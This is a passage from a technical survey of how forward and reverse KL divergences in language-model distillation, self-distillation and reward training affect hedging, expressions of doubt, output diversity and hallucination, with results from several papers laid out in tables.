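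The result also depends on how firmly the demonstrator rules out wrong answers. Suppose the nine wrong answers share a total probability of 0.01% instead of 1%. Under reverse KL, if the demonstrator says "I don't know" 5% of the time, the imitator says it 99% of the time. If the demonstrator says it 0.01% of the time, the imitator says it 22% of the time. A demonstrator who is nearly always right but occasionally admits ignorance may therefore produce a very cautious imitator.

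The calculation does not depend on the content of the response. If the demonstrator said "1900" 5% of the time on every question, and 1900 were always wrong, the reverse KL imitator would say "1900" about 70% of the time. Reverse KL favours responses that the demonstrator has some chance of giving in every situation, so it favours hedging only if the demonstrator hedges. The same derivation applies to refusal when the hidden information is whether a request is harmful.

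Reverse KL can also make hedging more selective. Suppose the demonstrator says "I don't know" 5% of the time, however hard the question is. An imitator trained with reverse KL will also say it 5% of the time on questions it can answer, because it can copy the demonstrator exactly there, but 70% of the time on the ten questions it cannot tell apart. With forward KL, the rate is 5% on both kinds. In principle, reverse KL could therefore teach a model to hedge on questions it can't answer, even if the demonstrator's hedging doesn't indicate which questions those are.

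These figures describe the best possible imitator, which training may not reach. Reverse KL barely changes the score of a reply that the imitator rarely gives, so an imitator that almost never says "I don't know" at the start will be slow to learn it. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how overconfidence affects the gradient for about 75,000 next-token distributions saved from their training runs. When they moved each distribution 99.9% of the way towards certainty, the reverse KL gradient shrank to 1.7% of its original size and the Jensen-Shannon gradient to 3.5%, while the forward KL gradient more than doubled. A model that is already very confident may therefore learn little hedging from reverse KL in a training run of ordinary length.

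A student trained by on-policy distillation with reverse KL can lose much of its teacher's uncertainty. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that 6.8% of one such student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5% of its teacher's. This measurement doesn't compare reverse KL with other divergences, and it counts uncertain tokens rather than hedging words.

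### Blind guesses on unfamiliar questions

Real language models show the averaging predicted for forward KL. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" from fine-tuning questions outside its knowledge, and falls back on it when later asked unfamiliar questions. The blind guess is the distribution over replies that minimizes total loss on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, this is the arithmetic mean of the reply distributions in those examples.

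They tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B. To find out which questions were unfamiliar to the model, they gave it a few worked examples before any fine-tuning and measured how well it answered. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they used the probability the model gave to the correct letter.

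Two models were trained on MMLU data that differed only in the unfamiliar examples. In the first model's data, the correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the correct letter for an unfamiliar question was B half the time and C the other half. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

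The TriviaQA runs tested whether a model could learn to abstain:

| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Increasingly, wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | Increasingly, "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture of answers and "I don't know", with no more abstention than on familiar questions |

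The result from random labels is the most useful for assessing the information gap argument. The model trained on them was given "I don't know" as often as the model that learned to abstain selectively, but it did not learn when to use it. If people and models have different gaps in their knowledge, a human demonstrator's admissions of ignorance may match the model's gaps no better than random labels do. The selective labels worked because Kang and colleagues tested the model before writing them, which avoided the problem Schulman described. This is much harder for long replies, because a biography, for example, may mix facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't, and someone would have to remove only the second kind.

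Kang and colleagues found the same fallback in reinforcement learning, where the model answers unfamiliar questions with whichever reply earns the highest reward on average across them. They gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess on a four-option question earns −1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

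These experiments changed the labels and the rewards but not the divergence, so they support the arithmetic mean but do not test the geometric one. Training with reverse KL would have required more than labels.

### Self-distillation removes expressions of doubt

In self-distillation, developers deliberately create an information gap by showing the teacher something the student doesn't see, such as a worked solution. Hossain and colleagues measured how much this helps by cutting off a student's attempts at math problems partway and having a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model continue them. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's extra information therefore matters most on failed attempts, where the student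 is least able to reproduce it.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied what happens to the student's language. They counted ten words that often signal doubt in a model's reasoning, such as "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, solved 100 problems that it found fairly hard, with different amounts of help:

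| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its private reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A reply written with the help of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the fall in doubt words comes from the replies getting shorter. But doubt words also became less frequent, falling from about 14 per thousand tokens without help to about 5 with the full solution.

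A model that has seen the solution can justifiably answer without hesitation, but a student trained to copy it will answer with just as little hesitation when it hasn't seen the solution. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 800 of its own correct replies, written with or without help. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy, in per cent, on four mathematics tests.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
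|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| After replies written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| After replies written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every reply in both sets was correct, so the damage did not come from wrong answers in the training data.

On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, a method in which the teacher sees a correct solution and scores the student's own text. Relative to its starting value, accuracy fell by about 40% on the 2024 AIME problems and about 15% on AMC 2023. They also used GPT-5.4 to count expressions of uncertainty, including phrases not covered by the ten words. The average fell from 21.4 per reply before training to 9.2 afterwards. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised the average to 24.4 and improved accuracy slightly.

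The model's token-level entropy also fell, from 0.378 to 0.248, so its next-token predictions became more certain, as its language did. Entropy and language need not change together. With Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, SDPO shortened the replies but left entropy almost unchanged, at 0.099 compared with 0.100.

Kim and colleagues tested whether suppressing doubt itself lowers accuracy, since the loss of doubt might be only a side effect of whatever does. They trained the DeepSeek model with ordinary reinforcement learning plus a penalty on the ten doubt words. Accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the drop in accuracy, but the penalty also shortened the reasoning, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

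An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the words might matter. The researchers cut off failed solutions by two base models and inserted a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", without indicating where the error was. The models then reached the right answer in around 15% of cases. The gain over restarting from the same point without the inserted doubt was largest when the cut came near the end of a solution, where restarting alone almost never helped.

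Much of this doubt is misplaced. Across four reasoning models, an average of only 24% of the corrections prompted by suspicion alone occurred in solutions that had gone wrong. Doubt can still be worthwhile if rechecking a correct step uses only some extra tokens, while missing an error leaves the answer wrong. But it serves a different purpose from telling a user that an answer may be wrong. A model could stop writing "wait" and "hmm" and still say "I'm not certain" at the end, but these experiments did not test whether it does.

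### When losing doubt hurts

Self-distillation does not always reduce accuracy. Earlier work on SDPO found that it made replies shorter and more accurate on science questions, tool use and programming. Kim and colleagues attributed the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions come from the same types as the training questions. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 training problems, and the test problems are new.

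To check this, they trained Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with replies up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to keep its training score below reinforcement learning's. On unseen tests, SDPO did worst after training on the fewest problems, which suggests the brief, confident style works well on familiar problems but poorly on new ones.

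Nguyen and colleagues also got different results in different subjects. SDPO clearly improved Qwen3-8B on biology questions. But when they trained gpt-oss-20b on mathematics with added token scores from a teacher with hidden information, all five versions scored between 24% and 34%, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning on final answers alone. The model and training method changed along with the subject, so the comparison does not show that the subject caused the difference.

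Model size seems to matter too. In thinking mode, Qwen3-1.7B lost 46% of its starting accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, while Qwen3-8B lost 12%. Asking the DeepSeek teacher to write with more uncertainty raised its doubt words from 9 to 31 per reply when it had the solution in view. That was far below the 182 it used without help, and the student's accuracy still fell substantially.

Another remedy is to train only where the teacher's hidden knowledge makes little difference. Hossain and colleagues applied the loss only to attempts that had reached a correct answer, and showed the teacher another of the student's attempts instead of the written solution. On average over three mathematics competitions, standard self-distillation improved an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.14 points, while their version improved it by about 3.2. Both methods used a forward KL loss with a cap on each token's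 contribution, so the difference came from which attempts were used for training and what the teacher saw.

### Changing the divergence in self-distillation

Kim and colleagues varied the teacher's input, how often the teacher was updated and how many problems the student trained on, but they did not vary the divergence either. Their paper defines self-distillation with reverse KL, but its list of settings gives Jensen-Shannon for the SDPO runs, so the results are not evidence about reverse KL. Fine-tuning on the helped replies, which uses forward KL, also reduced accuracy. The damage therefore occurs with at least two divergences, and the more likely cause is the confident teacher that both methods share.

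The two means suggest that no divergence would fully prevent the loss of doubt. Suppose a problem can be solved by either of two routes, and the student, unsure which to take, writes "Wait" 20% of the time. The teacher has seen a solution, which is equally likely to use either route. It gives the route in that solution a probability of 0.97, the other route 0.01 and "Wait" 0.02. Forward KL would reduce the student's "Wait" to 2%, and reverse KL to about 9%. Reverse KL preserves more of the doubt because the teacher gives "Wait" the same probability whichever solution it has seen, but it still loses more than half.

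That calculation keeps the teacher fixed. Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL can do much worse when the teacher changes with the student. They trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct by self-distillation on chemistry questions, using the weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence with different weights. Entropy fell steadily as the weight moved from forward towards reverse KL, and collapsed with reverse KL. Access to the solution makes the teacher more certain, reverse KL makes the student more certain still, and the student then becomes the next teacher. The usual setting, halfway between the two directions, kept entropy stable.

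Entropy also collapsed at that halfway setting when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. A teacher that changed slowly, as a running average of past students, prevented this. Kim and colleagues tried the same averaging rate on mathematics and found that it still shortened replies and reduced accuracy more than a fixed teacher did. An averaging rate that keeps entropy stable on chemistry questions may therefore be too fast for more varied problems.

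Zucchet and Linderman ran each setting once and measured entropy rather than expressions of doubt. Accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between settings unless entropy collapsed. Their main runs also used chemistry questions, where a brief, confident style does little harm, although results were similar on a set of school mathematics problems. The experiment shows that the divergence affects how certain a self-distilled model becomes. It does not show whether a better choice of divergence would have kept the "wait" and "perhaps" that the mathematics models lost.

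Researchers can change the training target as well as the divergence. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teacher's distribution with a weighted geometric mean of the teacher's and the student's, so that a token needs some probability under the student, the version of the model that has not seen the solution. The student's weight rises where the two disagree, up to 15%, and averaged only 3% to 6%. On four sciences, final entropy was 33% to 98% higher than with SDPO. On graduate-level chemistry questions outside the training set, SDPO's accuracy fell from 40% to 29% during training, while the model trained on the mixed target finished at 42%.

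## Diversity of outputs

Entropy is easy to track during training because it needs only the model's probabilities, but it doesn't show whether two replies differ in a way that a reader would notice. Researchers therefore also compare the replies themselves, or count how many problems a model solves in several attempts.

| Measure | Calculation | Score for a varied model |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Average entropy of the next-token distribution | High |
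| Distinct-n | Different sequences of n words, as a share of all such sequences | Near 1 |
| Self-BLEU | Overlap in short word sequences between each output and the model's other outputs | Near 0 |
| Pass@k | Share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts | Well above pass@1 |

### How the measures can disagree

Suppose one model picks between two equally likely plots at the first word of a story and then writes each plot the same way every time. Another model always tells the same story but picks between two equally likely synonyms in ten places. The entropy of a whole story is 0.69 nats for the model with two plots and 6.9 nats for the model with ten synonym choices, although most readers would find the two plots more varied.

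Entropy also counts mistakes as variety. In the example with four replies, imitator A gives a bad reply half the time and has an entropy of 1.39 nats, while the demonstrator's is 0.75.

Pass@k avoids this problem because wrong answers add nothing to the score. If two models both get 50% on single attempts, one that solves every problem half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%, while one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 50%. But pass@k does not measure whether the correct answers differ from one another, so a model that repeats one proof for each theorem can get full marks.

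Such disagreements also occur with real models. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* reports a Distinct-2 score of 0.755 for a student trained with forward KL and 0.600 for one trained with reverse KL. Their self-BLEU scores were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.34, with the reverse KL student slightly more diverse.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to creative questions. With a standard algorithm, the answers became more varied in wording (from 0.413 to 0.514 on a measure of word sequences) but less varied in meaning (from 0.220 to 0.192 on a separate measure).

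### MiniLLM and GKD

Much of the later work on reverse KL in language-model distillation builds on two papers that first appeared in 2023. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argued in *MiniLLM* that a small student cannot express everything its teacher might write, so forward KL makes it produce text that the teacher almost never would. They trained students on text the students had generated, minimizing the reverse KL over whole replies and accounting for each token's effect on later ones.

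That gradient is noisy, and students trained on it alone learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. Gu and colleagues corrected for reply length and gave the teacher's probabilities a 20% weight in the sampling. Without the length correction, a small GPT-2 student's best validation ROUGE-L score fell from 27.4 to 17.4, and without the teacher's influence it fell to 22.3. Reverse KL went down in these runs too, so a low value does not guarantee sensible text.

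The results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student were:

| | ROUGE-L, average of five tests | Distinct 4-word sequences, Dolly | Loss on reference replies, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 13 billion parameters | 29.4 | 99.3% | 3.55 |
| Forward KL on the dataset's replies | 27.5 | 99.4% | 3.93 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's replies | 27.5 | 99.3% | 3.91 |
| MiniLLM (reverse KL) | 29.7 | 99.0% | 3.95 |

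The last column, the loss on reference replies written by people, is the most informative about lost variety. This loss would rise sharply if the student had stopped giving those replies reasonable probability, but it was only 0.02 higher than with forward KL. The distinct-sequence scores barely distinguish the models, which all scored about 99%.

Gu and colleagues did not measure how much replies to the same prompt differed, which is where a mode-seeking student's lack of diversity should be clearest. They argued that one correct reply is enough for many applications. Their method also included ordinary next-token training on a large general corpus, which minimizes forward KL and may have preserved some coverage. The student wrote training text only in the MiniLLM runs, so the comparison changed the source of the text as well as the divergence.

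MiniLLM's average score is slightly above its teacher's. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher scored lower because it was trained only on text it hadn't generated. Sampling may be another reason. They sampled replies at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a student that concentrates its probability on likely tokens produces fewer unlikely ones. A developer could get a similar effect without retraining by lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

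Agarwal and colleagues tested how temperature and divergence interact in generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which lets a developer choose the divergence and the share of student-written training text separately. They distilled a 3-billion-parameter T5 model into a 77-million-parameter one to summarise news articles, and measured the variety of the summaries with self-BLEU. The students' summaries became steadily less varied as the loss moved from forward KL through the weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence to reverse KL.

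At a temperature of 1, the more mode-seeking losses gave better summaries. At lower temperatures, the differences in quality shrank and every student's summaries became less varied. Sampling from a forward KL student at a lower temperature therefore gave some of reverse KL's advantage in this test.

The best divergence also depended on the task:

| Task | Choice of words in testing | Result for on-policy training |
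|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Sampling at temperature 1 | Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon with β = 0.9 best, forward KL poor |
| News summaries | Most likely token each time | Small differences |
| English to German translation | Search for a likely whole sentence | Jensen-Shannon better than either KL, by less with a larger student |
| School mathematics | Most likely token each time | Forward KL strong, reverse KL also good |
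| General instructions, tested on exam questions and reasoning | Most likely token each time | Reverse KL much better than forward KL |

For the first row, Agarwal and colleagues also sharpened the teacher by setting its temperature to 0.1. That turns an 80–20 split into about a million to one, so the students were copying an almost deterministic teacher. Forward KL did poorly, which fits the rule that it leaves a student with more entropy than its teacher.

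Temperature cannot explain the last row, since those students always output their most likely token. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reverse KL kept the student on the main intent of an instruction, but they did not test this explanation. The table supports their advice to choose a divergence for each task, but it does not show which property of the task determines the best choice, because the task, the teacher and the student all changed between rows.

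### Separating the divergence from the source of the text

On-policy distillation has a reputation for making students' outputs less varied, and it usually combines student-written text with reverse KL. To separate the effects of these two choices, Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 teachers of three sizes into a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics problems, using both KL directions and both sources of text. They then measured the student's entropy on a separate set of problems.

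Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of text. Training on student-written text gave higher entropy than training on teacher-written text, although it has a reputation for lowering it. The source of the text had only a third to a half as much effect as the divergence. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the direction of the KL affects entropy much more than the source of the text does, particularly in short replies.

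The size of the teacher made almost no difference. That may not hold for other teachers, because these three had nearly equal entropy and their developers had distilled them all from the same larger models. Each setting had only one run, but the result went in the same direction in every comparison, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The experiments behind diversity-aware reverse KL include a similar comparison for quality. The figures are average ROUGE-L scores on five sets of instructions, for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher:

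| | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 22.90 | 23.51 |
| Reverse KL | 26.71 | 27.07 |

Changing the divergence made a difference of more than 3.5 points, while changing the text made a difference of about half a point. All these replies were sampled at temperature 1, so the gap between the divergences may again be smaller at lower temperatures.

### Entropy in self-distillation

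Entropy collapsed in Zucchet and Linderman's self-distillation runs with reverse KL, and they attribute this partly to how researchers justify on-policy training. Researchers who start from the reverse KL between whole replies end up training on text the student wrote, but they also commit themselves to using reverse KL at every token.

Most published self-distillation methods use other divergences. Zucchet and Linderman point out that one paper describes its method as reverse KL, although its code uses forward KL. A reader who relied on the paper's description would attribute its results to the wrong divergence.

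Software can save memory by comparing only the k most likely tokens, and entropy also depends on how it treats the remaining probability. It can rescale the k probabilities to sum to 1, as *D²-OPD* does, or keep the remainder as one extra item. When the k tokens were the student's most likely ones, entropy rose as k fell if the software kept the extra item, and changed little if it rescaled. In the small softmax model, this pattern reversed early in training when the k tokens were the teacher's most likely ones. Two experiments that both report "forward KL" may therefore produce students whose outputs differ in variety.

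Forward KL can instead make a student's outputs too diverse. In *E2-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation with forward KL and a fixed teacher. The entropy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student rose above the teacher's during training and stayed there. The teacher, which was given the solution, had low entropy when it wrote its own text but much higher entropy when it continued the student's. Training with forward KL passed this uncertainty to the student and increased it.

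One method compares the student's entropy with the teacher's at every token. It uses forward KL when the student is more certain than the teacher and reverse KL when the student is less certain. It gives little weight to tokens where the entropies nearly match, since a small error there could select the wrong direction of KL. The method improved accuracy on mathematics by up to 4.3 points over ordinary self-distillation. However, it also replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt with the solution to a similar problem, so the gain does not isolate the effect of switching divergences.

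### How errors on other tokens raise confidence

The student's limited capacity can make reverse KL raise a token's probability even when that probability is already correct. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* shows this by separating the next token in the training text, m, from all the others:

KL(q || p) = KL for the choice between m and the rest + (1 − q(m)) × D.

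Here D is the reverse KL among the other tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. The student can reduce the second term by fitting those tokens better or by raising q(m), which gives D less weight.

Suppose the student is too small to improve D. Setting the gradient on m's score to zero then gives

q(m)/(1 − q(m)) = e^D × p(m)/(1 − p(m)),

so the student's odds on m are too high by a factor of e^D. For example, the teacher gives "tea" 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "water" 0.1. After setting aside some probability for "tea", the student always gives a quarter of the rest to "coffee" and three quarters to "water", when it should be the other way round. D is then 0.55, and the best probability for "tea" under reverse KL is 72%. Under forward KL the weight on the second term is 1 − p(m), which the student cannot change, so the best probability for "tea" remains 60%.

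The calculation also applies to unlikely tokens. With the same D, a token that should have a probability of 10% gets 16%, which makes the distribution more even. Poorly fitted alternatives to a token therefore reduce variety mainly when that token is already likely, as the next token in a training text usually is. This is consistent with the cases in which Zucchet and Linderman saw reverse KL raise entropy.

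In the experiments, students trained with forward KL had an average confidence of 0.75 and students trained with reverse KL 0.91, which was more than the teacher's. Diversity-aware reverse KL replaces the factor 1 − q(m) with a constant, usually 0.5, so that raising q(m) no longer hides errors on other tokens. The average ROUGE-L scores were:

| Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Diversity-aware reverse KL |
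|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 to 4 billion parameters | 25.65 | 27.30 | 27.72 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 to 1 billion | 22.90 | 26.71 | 27.14 |
| OPT, 6.7 to 1.3 billion | 20.91 | 21.07 | 23.11 |

A control experiment multiplied the second term by a constant but kept the factor 1 − q(m). Llama models trained this way scored no better than those trained with plain reverse KL, which suggests that the improvement came from removing the factor.

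The method increased variety modestly. Distinct-2 rose from 0.601 to 0.622, about a seventh of the way to forward KL's 0.755. Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied text, fell from 0.34 to 0.325. On three sets of instructions, the Qwen3 student's entropy was 5% to 29% higher than with plain reverse KL. Forward KL's extra variety came with much lower ROUGE-L scores, so some of it was probably poor text, and a better method would not necessarily produce as much variety.

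### Forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

Most of a teacher's uncertainty falls on a minority of tokens, such as those where a solution could take several routes. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* uses reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL only where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats, which is about 15% to 20% of tokens. The forward KL term covers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so the student does not have to copy the many unlikely ones.

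The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. The pass@8 scores for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, in per cent, were:

| Loss on student-written text | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 85.0 | 67.5 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at every token | 86.2 | 75.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
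| Reverse KL, plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 87.6 | 75.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| Reverse KL, plus a reward for entropy | 86.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

The two students in the first two rows differ by one problem on each test, and each is ahead on two of the tests. This is surprising if reverse KL sacrifices variety and forward KL preserves it. Forward KL alone did not give the student a wider range of correct solutions, at least not within eight attempts.

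Combining the two directions of KL did better than using either alone. Adding forward KL at every token matched or beat adding it only at selected tokens on three of the four tests for pass@8, but the selective version had higher average accuracy on all four. The selective version therefore seems to keep the benefits of both directions while reducing single-attempt accuracy less.

The reward for entropy is a useful control because it kept the student's overall entropy about as high as the selective method did, but the student matched the teacher less closely at tokens where the teacher was uncertain. Two students with the same average entropy can therefore differ in whether they are uncertain where several continuations are reasonable.

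The gains over reverse KL were larger for a 4-billion-parameter student, which trained on harder problems. They averaged 1.8 points in accuracy and 5.1 points in pass@8 over six tests. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the gain on the AIME problems grew with the number of attempts, up to 128, as one would expect if the method preserved rare but correct solutions. However, each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the individual figures are uncertain.

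### When the training data are narrow

Forward KL keeps a student's outputs at least as varied as its demonstrator's, on average. The student's outputs can still have little variety if the demonstrator's do, which is why supervised fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the OLMo 2 models.

Fine-tuning data can also omit variety that the demonstrator had. Suppose a writer is equally likely to answer a request for a poem in either of two styles, but the dataset contains only one poem per request. The model that best fits this dataset gives the recorded poem a probability of one and the other style a probability of zero. Forward KL doesn't penalise the model for omitting the second style, because that style isn't in the data for that request.

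A model applies what it learns from one request to similar ones. If half of the poems in the training data rhyme, and nothing in the requests predicts which, the model will give rhyming and unrhymed poems about equal probability until it starts to memorise individual examples. Extra capacity and repeated passes over a small dataset make memorisation easier, so a larger model's outputs can become less varied while its training loss improves.

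Collecting more than one reply per request would reduce this problem, as would access to the teacher's probabilities, which show how likely the alternatives were at each position. Neither remedy adds variety that the teacher lacks. If the teacher always writes the same kind of poem, a student that can copy it will do the same under any divergence.

### Reward training as a test of the idea

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate and less varied. If the model gets a reward for correct answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point, the training is also a form of distribution matching. Let b be the base model's distribution, R(y) the reward for reply y and c the strength of the penalty. With a reverse KL penalty, the objective is

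average reward − c × KL(q || b) = −c × KL(q || g) + a constant,

where g(y) is proportional to b(y) exp(R(y)/c). Maximising the reward therefore minimises the reverse KL from q to the target g.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to this use of reverse KL. They define a target that removes the base model's wrong answers and keeps its correct ones in their original proportions. They train towards it with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0, through squared Hellinger distance at α = 0.5, to reverse KL at α = 1.

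Apart from a cap on very large values, the reward in this method is (p/q)^(1 − α) − 1, where p is the target's probability. Suppose the model gives one correct proof 100 times less often than it should:

| α | Reward for that proof | Reward for a correct proof at the right frequency | Reward for a wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 0 | −1 |

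When α is small, a proof that the model seldom produces receives a large bonus to compensate for its rarity. When α is close to 1, the reward depends almost entirely on whether the proof is correct, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so training does little to preserve the model's rarer proofs.

Kruszewski and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and tested it on 200 problems it had not trained on. Small values of α gave the highest pass@256 of any method in the comparison, and values near 1 gave the highest pass@1. The target stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the choice of divergence can itself increase coverage while reducing precision. However, pass@256 varied by only about six percentage points across all the methods, or about a dozen problems.

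GX-Chen and colleagues locate the problem in the target. With a reverse KL penalty, the target's odds between two answers that the base model finds equally likely are exp((R₁ − R₂)/c). With a forward KL penalty, KL(b || q), the best distribution is instead c b(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where the number Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The two formulas look very different, but they can lead to similar results. Suppose the base model gives two answers half the time each, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9:

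| Penalty strength c | Better answer, reverse KL penalty | Better answer, forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95.2% |
| 0.001 | Almost exactly 100% | 99.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common strength for the KL penalty. At that strength, a model that solves the training problem perfectly will almost never give the answer with a reward of 0.9, whether the penalty is forward or reverse KL. Adding a forward KL penalty also doesn't make the whole objective a forward KL to a fixed target, so the usual expectation that forward KL covers every good answer doesn't apply.

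When two answers earn equal rewards, both penalties keep them in the base model's proportions. If the base model writes a common proof 15 times as often as an equally correct rare one, the ideal trained model does too, whatever the penalty strength. Kruszewski and colleagues build the same proportions into their target and regard this as preserving diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues regard it as a failure, because they want all good answers to be likely. The two groups agree on the mathematics here, but differ partly on how a diverse model should behave.

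GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The target can explain a preference for 1 but not the runs that ended up writing only 2, so something in the training process must also have reduced variety.

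Their remedy adjusts the reward of every answer above a chosen quality threshold to cancel the base model's preferences, which gives all of these answers the same probability in the target. In many runs, the model then wrote 1 and 2 about equally often, with either KL penalty. On the creative questions, the average number of functionally different answers rose from 4.01 before training to 4.14 with the reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with the forward one. With standard errors of about 0.25, the last two figures are too close to show that the direction of the penalty made a difference.

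## Hallucination and calibration

A student that assigns probability to text its teacher would never write seems likely to make false statements. Gu and colleagues chose reverse KL for MiniLLM partly for this reason, expecting a small student trained with it to be correct more often.

This argument treats text that the teacher rarely writes as false, but a teacher may repeat a popular myth often and mention an obscure fact rarely. No f-divergence measures truth. A student trained with forward KL does put extra probability on text the teacher rarely writes, but some of that text is nonsense, which readers notice, rather than plausible falsehoods, which they may believe.

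### Why a well-fitted model still makes errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training leads to false statements even if every statement in the training text is true. The paper uses the language model to classify replies as valid or invalid, then shows that a model that classifies badly must also generate errors.

Let V be the set of valid replies and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| members. The classifier accepts a reply if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of its test items come from the training distribution p, and the other half are wrong replies picked uniformly at random. Let A be the set of replies it accepts, and let δ be the size of the difference between q(A) and p(A), the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to that set. Then

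error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof is short. The classifier can reject valid text or accept errors, so

2 × misclassification rate = p(outside A) + (share of E that lies in A).

Every error in A has probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the second term is at most the probability that the model writes an error in A. The first term is at most q(outside A) + δ. The replies outside A are errors or valid replies. Each of these valid replies has probability at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Adding these terms gives the bound.

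Birthdays are a good example because nothing about a person reveals the date. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training distribution always gives the right date, and a model has memorised the birthdays for 80% of questions but has no information about the rest. It could treat the unknown birthdays in several ways:

| Reply to an unknown birthday | Error rate | δ | Forward KL (nats) |
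|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 19.9% | 0 | 1.18 |
| The same date every time | 19.9% | 0.20 | Infinite |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | Infinite |

The model in the last row makes no errors, but it outputs "I don't know" for a fifth of the questions, a response that never occurs in the training distribution. Minimizing forward KL selects the model in the first row.

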